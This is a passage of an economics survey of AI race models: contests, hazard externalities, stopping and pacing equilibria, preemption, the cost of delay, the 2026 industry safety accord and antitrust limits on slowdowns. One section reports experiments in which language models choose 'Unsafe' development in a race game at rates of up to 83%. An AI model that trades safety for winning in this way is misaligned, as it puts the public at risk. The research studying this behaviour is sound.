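Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each competitor can leave part of the safety work to the other. These races resemble AI in 2026 more closely than races in which only the winner is dangerous, since several companies have powerful models in use at the same time.

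### A contest in which the losers also pay

Armstrong's teams pay nothing to compete. In 2020 the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treated the race for AGI as an all-pay contest, in which everyone bears the cost of their own research and only the winner collects the prize. If team $i$ invests $x_i$ and its rival invests $x_j$, the chance that team $i$ wins is

$$a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i+x_i+x_j},$$

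where $a_i$ is the best chance its technology could ever give it and $b_i$ measures how hard the problem is. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as large as possible without losing money on average. If a unit of investment costs a fraction $c_i$ of the prize, the most a team can afford when it has no rival is

$$\frac{a_i}{c_i}-b_i.$$

Suppose the prize is $100 million, a unit of investment costs $5 million, and $b$ is 2 for both teams. Ana's $a$ is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.3. Ana can afford 6 units, so she spends $30 million for a 30% chance of the prize. If Ben entered against her, each unit would cost him $5 million and bring him less than $3.75 million in expected winnings, so he stays out.

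Naudé and Dimitri concluded that an AGI race will never have many competitors, which should make it easier to control. They found one way a weaker team could enter the race. In the example, if Ana cared about profit instead of winning, she would cut her investment to 1.5 units, leaving room for Ben to invest 2.5.

A handful of companies dominate frontier AI, as predicted. But in the strict version of the model, only the strongest team competes unless several are exactly equal, whereas in 2026 several unequal companies were each spending billions of dollars.

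An intermediate prize, for an advance that falls short of AGI, makes teams invest more. Suppose such an advance is worth $20 million and Ana has at most a 50% chance of achieving it. She then invests 8 units instead of 6, and her chance of reaching AGI rises from 30% to 32%. Naudé and Dimitri thought this made public control more urgent, but they also wanted governments to offer intermediate prizes, because a stronger team that spends more keeps weaker teams out.

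Naudé and Dimitri combined this with two other policies. One was a tax on the winner, low if its AGI was friendly to human interests and high if it was not. In the example, a 50% tax would cut Ana's investment to 2 units, and a 75% tax would stop it. The other was public procurement, in which a government or group of governments agrees to buy an AI that meets certain conditions, such as limits on what it may do by itself. A buyer can also get competing teams to cooperate, and they thought this suited AGI because they saw AGI as a single-best-effort good.

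The mathematics supports only part of this. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the contest does not deal with safety. Ana chooses how much to invest but not how careful to be, so a bigger budget could go entirely into speed. An intermediate prize would make AGI safer only if the buyer attached safety conditions and could check them. The tax has a similar problem. A government would have to judge how safe the AGI was before it did any damage, because after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to tax.

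### Dividing one pool of resources among more firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the chance of catastrophe equals the share of resources that the winning firm puts into speed. A firm gains 1 if it wins safely, and every firm loses 1 if anyone causes a catastrophe. Firm $i$ reaches AGI at a rate of $x_i$ a year, its AGI is catastrophic with probability $D_i$, and the interest rate is 10%. As in Loury's patent race, its expected payoff is

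$$\frac{x_i(1-D_i)-\left(x_1D_1+\dots+x_nD_n\right)}{0.10+x_1+\dots+x_n}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the firm's own chance of a safe win, and the bracket is the danger from all the firms together. If the whole pool would bring AGI in a year on average when spent only on speed, each firm's best choice leads to these results:

| Firms sharing the pool | Chance that AGI is catastrophic | Average value to each firm when somebody reaches AGI |
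|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | +0.71 |
| 2 | 22.1% | +0.17 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 29.1% | −0.22 |

With ten firms, each would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but they all race. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the other nine. It would lose about 0.29 on average when one of them reached AGI, compared with 0.22 if it stayed in and had some chance of winning. Dziuda gives the same reason in an article by UChicago Harris (2026). In the research paper, firms likewise race above a critical market size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

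Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that this lowers the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical size and raises it when there are more. In the example, the critical size is three firms. Giving each firm ten times the resources (enough to reach AGI alone in one year instead of ten, if it spent everything on speed) lowers the risk from 23.9% to 21.4% with two firms, doesn't change it with three, and raises it from 29.1% to 30.8% with ten.

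The reason is that firms in a two-firm race expect to benefit from AGI, while firms in a ten-firm race expect to lose from it. The two firms hurry partly because delay costs them money. If they have plenty of resources, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can put more effort into safety. In the ten-firm race, each firm has some reason to hold back to postpone AGI, but this achieves less if its rivals have plenty of resources, because they will reach AGI soon whatever it does.

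A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with very few firms. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda suggesting that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But nobody knows whether the present market is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much safety a given budget can provide. The assumption of a fixed pool of resources also fits advanced chips, which are in limited supply, better than it fits money, since a new company can bring in investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

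*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument about shared harm further. In its model, each player faces the same risk of catastrophe whoever deploys, so the risk cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy, and a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. The risk doesn't cancel out in Armstrong's race, because a team that wins can make the outcome safer than its rival would have.

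An earlier model by one of the same economists leads to a different conclusion about the number of players. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that all the players release their technology and that the least restrained one determines the risk for everyone. Looser restraints make a product more competitive, so a player that is more careful than another reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore settle on the same level of restraint. The highest level they can sustain depends only on the player that most wants to win.

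From that common level, a player that loosens its restraints by 1% raises its chance of winning by

$$\alpha\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

percentage points, where $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ is how decisive a competitive advantage is. If $\alpha$ is 1, this comes to 0.25 points with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The more rivals a player has, the less a small advantage helps it. The danger from loosening its restraints shrinks less, because a catastrophe would wipe out the player whether or not it was going to win. As long as players care much more about surviving than winning, two rivals are the worst case.

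Polborn's players don't share a budget, and a single careless one is enough to cause the catastrophe. In the 2026 model, a new firm takes resources from the others, and they respond by giving up safety. Merging two AI companies could therefore reduce the risk if they were competing for the same chips, and increase it if it turned a market of three into a duel. A single developer takes less risk than competing ones in both models. (Whether that developer should be a public laboratory is a separate question.)

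### How people and language models play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simple race for money. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. These were the payoffs per round:

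| Own choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. The winner then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser always kept their round payoffs.

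In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If the maximum risk was 90% and one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would take the whole prize and expect to earn about 99. Each player therefore wants to be slightly less safe than the other. But if both always chose Unsafe, each would expect to earn only about 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and the players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In analyses they had not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Falling behind also tended to make people play less safely.

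In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave language models the same game and compared the models' choices with those of 340 people from the first experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

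GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a person. People varied widely, and a rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move. It predicted very little about GPT-5.4-nano's next move. Most of the other models also used a narrower range of strategies than people did.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In a separate test of five of the seven, describing a company's executive in the prompt as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave if they had real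 influence over a company's decisions.

The game also leaves out the hazard externality, because the risk falls only on the winner. When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe harm no one, and each expects to earn about 61, slightly more than the 59 from always playing safe. The human experiment is evidence that people take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking, but it does not test whether they would hold back to protect others.

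### Sharing the prize

Most of these models have a single prize. Where the runner-up also earns something, a company has less to lose by letting a rival go first. Bova and colleagues use Armstrong's model to study a "windfall clause", a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away a share $\tau$, enmity falls to

$$e\times\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w},$$

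where $w$ is how bad the companies consider it for the money to go to those causes, on the same scale as enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and Ana leads by 0.3, so that her safety level is 0.3. If the winner must give half the prize to causes that everyone values fully ($w=0$), enmity halves and her safety level doubles to 0.6. If $w$ is 0.4, her safety level rises to 0.48.

Even without a windfall clause, price competition can reduce the pressure to cut corners, because it leaves the winner with a smaller prize and the others with some customers. The race models therefore probably exaggerate that pressure for an ordinary new AI model that rivals will match within months. They fit better if companies expect the first AGI to bring a permanent lead. A windfall clause would be most valuable in that case but also hardest to enforce, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it.

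### Releasing a system and taking it back

In these models, deployment also tends to be a single event that ends the race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, divide deployment into two periods. A firm can release its AI at once and withdraw it in the second period if it turns out to be unsafe, or it can test the AI privately first, which gives a less certain answer about whether it is safe. Releasing first brings a larger market share.

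Competition can lead firms to release too early to gain an advantage over a rival. But if private tests are unreliable and the firms' systems are similar, each firm may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn from the result without risk. Fewer firms then enter than would maximize their joint profit. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from premature release to too little entry, and finally to a point where firms correctly choose not to release immediately.

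Choi and colleagues also show that a single developer chooses the right release date when its share of the liability for harm equals its share of the total benefit. If the firm earns $10 million and its customers gain $30 million, it receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of any harm. Making it pay for all the harm would make it too cautious. When firms compete, the right liability is not enough, because each still wants to be first.

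These results depend heavily on whether a developer can withdraw a product. Withdrawal is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has copied itself elsewhere or helped someone make a biological weapon.

### When safety work makes a product better

The assumption that safety always slows a team down is the easiest to question. In a forum discussion of the Armstrong paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter suggested that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that sometimes deletes users' files is unsafe and also hard to sell.

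In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If safety work also made the AI more useful, so that each unit lowered the score by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling the range of capabilities. With an enmity of 1, capabilities between 0 and 1, and no information, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. If safety work raised the score, every team would choose full safety.

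Safety and speed probably help each other for some faults and conflict for others. Customers notice unreliable answers and leave, so a company that fixes them gains sales. They are much less likely to notice a fault that would appear only in a more capable model, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. A company therefore has little commercial reason to spend three months looking for such a fault while a rival prepares its next release. Making a system more reliable can also add to the danger, because people will trust it with more important tasks, including some in which an undiscovered fault would do more damage.

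## Why firms that prefer to slow down keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but he thought an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

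Some firms would race whatever their rivals did, and only a penalty or a ban would stop them. Firms like those Hassabis and Amodei described would stop if they could be sure that their rivals were stopping too. In most of the race models so far, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to its rival. To see why willing firms might still fail to stop, we need models in which they watch each other.

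### How far two watchful rivals go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from pushing the technology forward, so it depends only on the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped. A disaster wipes out both firms' profits.

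Suppose that further development raises Ana's profit at a rate of 30% a year because her product improves. If Ben is level with her and stops developing, her profit rises at a rate of another 50% a year because she takes his customers. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per year if none has happened yet, starts at 0.2 and grows by 40% a year.

If Ana and Ben could sign a binding agreement on when to stop, they would ignore the customers they take from each other and stop when the hazard reached 0.3, after about one year. Acting alone, Ana compares stopping with pulling ahead while Ben stands still, so she also counts the extra 50% and continues until the hazard reaches 0.8. Ben does the same, so neither pulls ahead.

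Fudenberg and Koh prove that this is an upper bound if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Ana can safely stop there because Ben will see it, and pulling ahead of her is no longer worth the risk to him. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In the example, it comes earlier than the upper bound because a rival that far behind has few customers left to take.

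| Stopping point | Years of development | Hazard per year | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound without an agreement | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound without an agreement | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

These rates come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and are not estimates for AI. At these rates, the firms can continue to the upper bound. Even the lower bound is well beyond the point they would have agreed on, although they observe each other perfectly.

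The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping does not remove the hazard, and a firm considers only how much further development would add to it. In the example, there would then be no upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a severe but constant hazard cannot stop such a race, because firms that already face great danger have little left to lose.

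### Late news and doubtful rivals

AI companies do much of their work in private, so Ben may not learn for some time that Ana has stopped. Until he does, she falls behind and still faces the danger from his work. If each firm would take long enough to learn that the other had stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

In another of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25%, and the interest rate is 10%. The firms can then race forever in equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may go past the upper bound while they wait, though not by much if news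 is very fast.

Doubt about the rival is a bigger obstacle. Suppose Ana thinks Ben may be the kind of competitor who never stops, even when stopping would serve his own interests. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. With the same rates and an average delay of two years, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster |
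| 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop together at once, or both race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms can stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

Two willing firms can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can go first and hope that the other follows. Going first takes more trust. In the middle zone, each firm would stop if it expected the other to stop too, but would not go first. In the top zone, a firm would rather go first than race forever. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the probability that two willing firms never stop is below 5%.

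The boundaries are this low because the danger is extreme. If both firms stop safely, each one's future profits are worth about ten times its current annual profit, compared with 1.2 times if they race, so even a small chance that both stop is worth gambling on. If the danger were milder, each firm would need to trust the other more before stopping.

Shortening the time it takes a firm to learn that its rival has stopped can do harm before it helps. Suppose that each firm gives the other only an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the two can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation would mean years of danger. With faster news, waiting is less dangerous, so each firm is tempted to keep working until it sees that the other has stopped. When the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends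 in disaster. Below seven months, a firm would learn of its rival's stop quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile for the rival, and cooperation becomes possible again.

This problem arises only when trust is low, but rivals who distrust each other are the most likely to ask for monitoring, so a modest improvement in monitoring could leave them worse off. Public statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei may raise trust a little, although a firm that meant to keep racing would also have good reason to make them.

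### Pausing and starting again

A real AI company can resume work after a pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this by letting two firms change speed whenever they like. In its model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than full-speed development. Disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of safety knowledge, even during a pause.

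Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Slowing to half speed would lower their profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, so both would be better off slowing down if racing carried a hazard above about 10% a year. But each firm must also resist racing ahead while the other holds back.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader pauses once it has moved a chosen distance ahead of safety. When the two firms are level and not too far ahead of safety, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance alongside it. The prospect that the rival will start racing again can keep each firm from pulling ahead.

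When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing can be equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, because a firm that hides new capabilities until release can build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the gap between development and release, the more tempting it is to speed up. Reports on a company's internal models would therefore help its rivals more than tests of the products it sells would.

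### Deploying at a loss

In these models, more danger makes restraint easier to sustain. The opposite happens in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the shared risk cancels out.

Suppose that a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other firm. Deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 60% chance that the AGI is safe. If it is not, each firm loses $200 billion. In billions, Ana expects

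$$0.6\times100-0.4\times200-10=-30$$

if she deploys first, and

$$-0.4\times200=-80$$

if Ben does. She deploys at an expected loss of $30 billion to avoid an expected loss of $80 billion. If the catastrophe would cost each firm $500 billion, the two figures become −150 and −200, so she still gains $50 billion by going first.

Tan calls the range of prizes in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, Ana deploys at an expected loss whenever the prize is worth between about $17 billion and $150 billion. A planner who counted both firms' losses would not deploy for a prize of less than $283 billion. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the prize Ana needs to break even without changing the smallest prize for which she wants to beat Ben.

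The result depends on Ana's belief that Ben will deploy if she does not. If her restraint led him to hold back too, she would wait, because zero is better than a loss of 30. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, one firm stopping can lead the other to stop. Tan's model better describes a last-minute decision about a single launch that nobody can undo, while theirs are closer to years of development in which each firm can watch and respond.

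Developers who trust their own safety work more than their rivals' have even more reason to go first. If Ana thinks Ben's AGI has only a 50% chance of being safe, she expects to lose $100 billion by letting him go first, so going first is worth $70 billion to her instead of $50 billion. Ben may believe the same about her, and the larger the catastrophe they fear, the more reason both have to hurry.

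Tan expects monitoring to ease the race while both firms are far from AGI. When they are close, however, monitoring could intensify it, because a firm that sees its rival about to deploy may release an unsafe system to be first.

### The price of one more month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much safety a firm must gain before it will accept another month of delay. In the model, each of $N$ identical firms divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. A firm can delay the arrival of very advanced AI by putting a smaller share into capability research.

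Let $V$ be the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard when every firm delays together. A reduction of 0.01 raises the chance of survival by about 1%. The firms also discount future profits by a fraction $r$ each month. Under a common rule they all arrive together, so a delay does not change who wins the prize. They accept another month if

$$V\ge r.$$

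A firm that slows down alone produces only $1/N$ of the total hazard, so its month of delay brings a safety gain of $V/N$. It still loses $r$ through discounting, and it becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. Let $k$ measure how much a head start matters, so that a month's lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by $e^k$. Among equal firms, a month's delay lowers a firm's chance of winning by

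$$k\times\frac{1}{N}\times\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Multiplying this by the value of the prize and dividing by what the firm expects to be worth gives a proportional loss of $k(N-1)p/N$, where $p$ is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The firm therefore accepts another month only if

$$\frac{V}{N}\ge r+\frac{k(N-1)p}{N},\quad\text{or}\quad V\ge Nr+k(N-1)p.$$

Gan's main case has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a $k$ of 0.075 and a prize that makes up half the industry's value. For example, each firm might be worth $100 billion without the prize, and the prize $300 billion. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected value is $200 billion. A month's delay cuts that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs the firm $5 billion, and discounting costs another $0.5 billion. The total loss is 2.75% of the firm's value. Since the firm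 causes only a third of the hazard, $V$ must be three times that percentage, or about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, a safety gain of 0.25% would be enough to justify a month's delay. A racing firm needs 8.3%, or 33 times as much, to accept the same delay. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that 8.3%, and the hazard externality accounts for 0.5. The other 7.5 come from competition for the prize, which is business stealing because some firm will win the prize however fast they all go.

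The hazard externality in this model covers only the damage to rival firms, although everyone else would bear most of the harm in a real catastrophe. The common rule would maximise the firms' combined payoff, and it also leaves out what customers lose while they wait for better AI. A planner who counted both might choose a different speed.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan applies the hurdles to a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

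| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing firms | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality, but a contest for the prize | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but a hazard externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

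The inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of firms come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also imposed the racing speed by assuming that racing firms put half their computing power into capability research and then choosing the value of $k$ that would make them do so. The model therefore cannot be used to predict how fast companies will race. If a head start mattered half as much, the period would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

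Gan shows that discounting and the hazard externality do not by themselves explain such a fast race. Together they would make a firm refuse a month's delay only if the delay reduced the hazard by less than 0.75%. At the assumed racing speed, a month's delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%, so something else must be making the firms hurry.

The share of the risk we attribute to the contest depends on whether we remove it before or after the other cause, the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap to the contest. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A firm that ignores two-thirds of the hazard from its own work will take three times as much risk for the same chance at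 the prize.

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Hazard reduction a racing firm needs to accept a month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

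In the 25% case, the hazard externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of $k$ makes the firms choose the assumed racing speed, because they would go faster even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the chance of catastrophe at full speed. They still leave real doubt about which case is closer to the truth.

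The benefit of delay also depends on safety research. In the model, a year of research at the usual rate cuts the later hazard by about 64%. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and firms would not slow down even under a common rule.

Even a research share of 0.06% would eventually leave a firm with substantial computing power for research, because the model also assumes that each firm's total keeps doubling every six months. Over 69 months the total would grow about 2,900-fold, so by the end 0.06% of it would exceed all the computing power the firm had at the start. Customers and investors probably would not pay for such growth while the AI models improved so slowly.

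### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

Open publication would remove both causes. If every firm published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no contest to win. The firms would also share one frontier, and each would consider the whole hazard that its research created. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

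Real publication would fall short of what the model assumes. A delay before publishing would give the firm a temporary lead, any research kept private would restore the reason to race, and foreign rivals could use the published results. The model also assumes that publication does not reduce the prize. In practice, a company that gave away its discoveries would capture a smaller share of their value and might not be able to pay for the work.

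Restraint by one firm achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three firms cuts its capability research to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. How rivals respond to a smaller cut depends on the value of the prize. With three firms, they slow a little if the prize is worth more than three times what each firm is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

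A promise by all three firms would not last either. At the common-rule speed, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25%, and a firm acting for itself would keep waiting only for a much larger reduction. Each firm would gain by breaking the promise, even if it believed the others would keep theirs.

### Whether the companies can make the rule themselves

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier development to give safety research time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Critics replied that government intervention might mostly protect the leading companies and their profits. In the race models, a slowdown can raise the firms' profits as well as reduce the danger, so the fact that they would gain does not show why they support one.

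On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

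*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". It has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also supported the rapid expansion of data centres, which would give the companies more computing power to race with.

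The companies have since accepted some deadlines. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much by speeding up. It could make the race less dangerous if it led to more safety work. Suppose every firm raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. Racing firms would offset part of the benefit by putting 75% into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

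Audits might also help rivals trust one another, an effect this model leaves out. But a company would need to know what its competitors' auditors had found, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. The accord's text allows for its commitments to be turned into law, which would make the controls compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

Anthropic has slowed one part of its work without waiting for its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

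The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, which is about 5% to 7% of the delay. It makes sense that the effect is much smaller than the delay, since Anthropic continues its other research and the delay does not bind its competitors. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic might learn about safety during the delay, or whether its example will make rivals more willing to follow. In the model where firms can pause and resume, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader may do best to pause while a follower catches up, so a pause by one company need not be a mistake.

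A joint slowdown could achieve more, but antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because such agreements leave customers with less choice and higher prices. An agreement to delay better AI models could have the same effect, whatever its purpose.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Telling rivals that it would slow down if they did is one of the few ways a company can build trust with them, but the subscribers cite such statements as evidence of collusion.

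For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies learn which kinds of cooperation the authorities considered acceptable without giving them general permission to collude, but it would not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits.

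US law already treats some kinds of cooperation more leniently than others. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint research ventures and work on common standards get a "rule of reason" review, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. He suggests distinguishing rules on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is clear for a shared safety test but less clear for a limit on speed, because the limit also affects when customers get a better product.

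A law that set the limit would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would not need an agreement with one another. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. But somebody would still have to check that every company was waiting. In Gan's main case, a firm that secretly got a year ahead of two equal rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%.

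## Ways for a state to buy or steer research without running it

A state can limit by law how fast companies develop AI. It can also change what they earn, by paying for research it wants or taking a share of the winner's reward. Which works best depends on what the state knows before the research starts and what it can check afterwards.

### What the state has to know

Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer's *Intellectual Property* (2002) describes it as the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on what firms know and the state doesn't.

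Suppose an invention costs $40 million to develop. The firm can tell in advance whether it will be worth $100 million or $20 million to society, but the state can't. If a patent lets the firm keep half the value, the firm expects $50 million from the good invention and $10 million from the poor one, so it develops only the good one. With a flat prize of $50 million, it would develop either.

If the state can tell which invention is good, it can offer the $50 million for that one alone. The firm then has the same incentive as with a patent, and nobody has to pay a monopoly price to use the result. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) points out that a prize lets the state set the goal without choosing the firm or the method. A research contract requires more knowledge, because the state has to pick a firm and judge what the work should cost.

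Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, add that the buyer should share more of the risk when the research is riskier, by covering costs in advance or committing to pay. They favour prizes when the buyer knows what it needs but not which technology will provide it.

| Tool | Who picks the approach | Who pays for failure | Effect when only the best result counts |
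|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Firm | Firm | Strong effort, but firms hurry and crowd onto the likeliest approach |
| Prize | Firm | Firm | Much the same race; safety counts only if the rules test for it |
| Research contract | State and firm | State | State can assign different approaches and require safety work; effort may be weaker |
| Grant | Researcher, within a chosen field | State | Less reason to hide dead ends; effort depends on wanting the next grant |
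| Tax credit | Firm | Firm and state | More research of every kind, including duplicates |
| Milestone contract | Firm; state sets the stages | Shared | State limits the number of teams and can make a safety test one of the stages |
| Advance purchase | Firm | Mostly the firm | Strong effort; several firms can win if the state buys from more than one |
| Patent buyout | Firm | Firm | A larger reward draws in more firms; anyone can use the result, safely or not |
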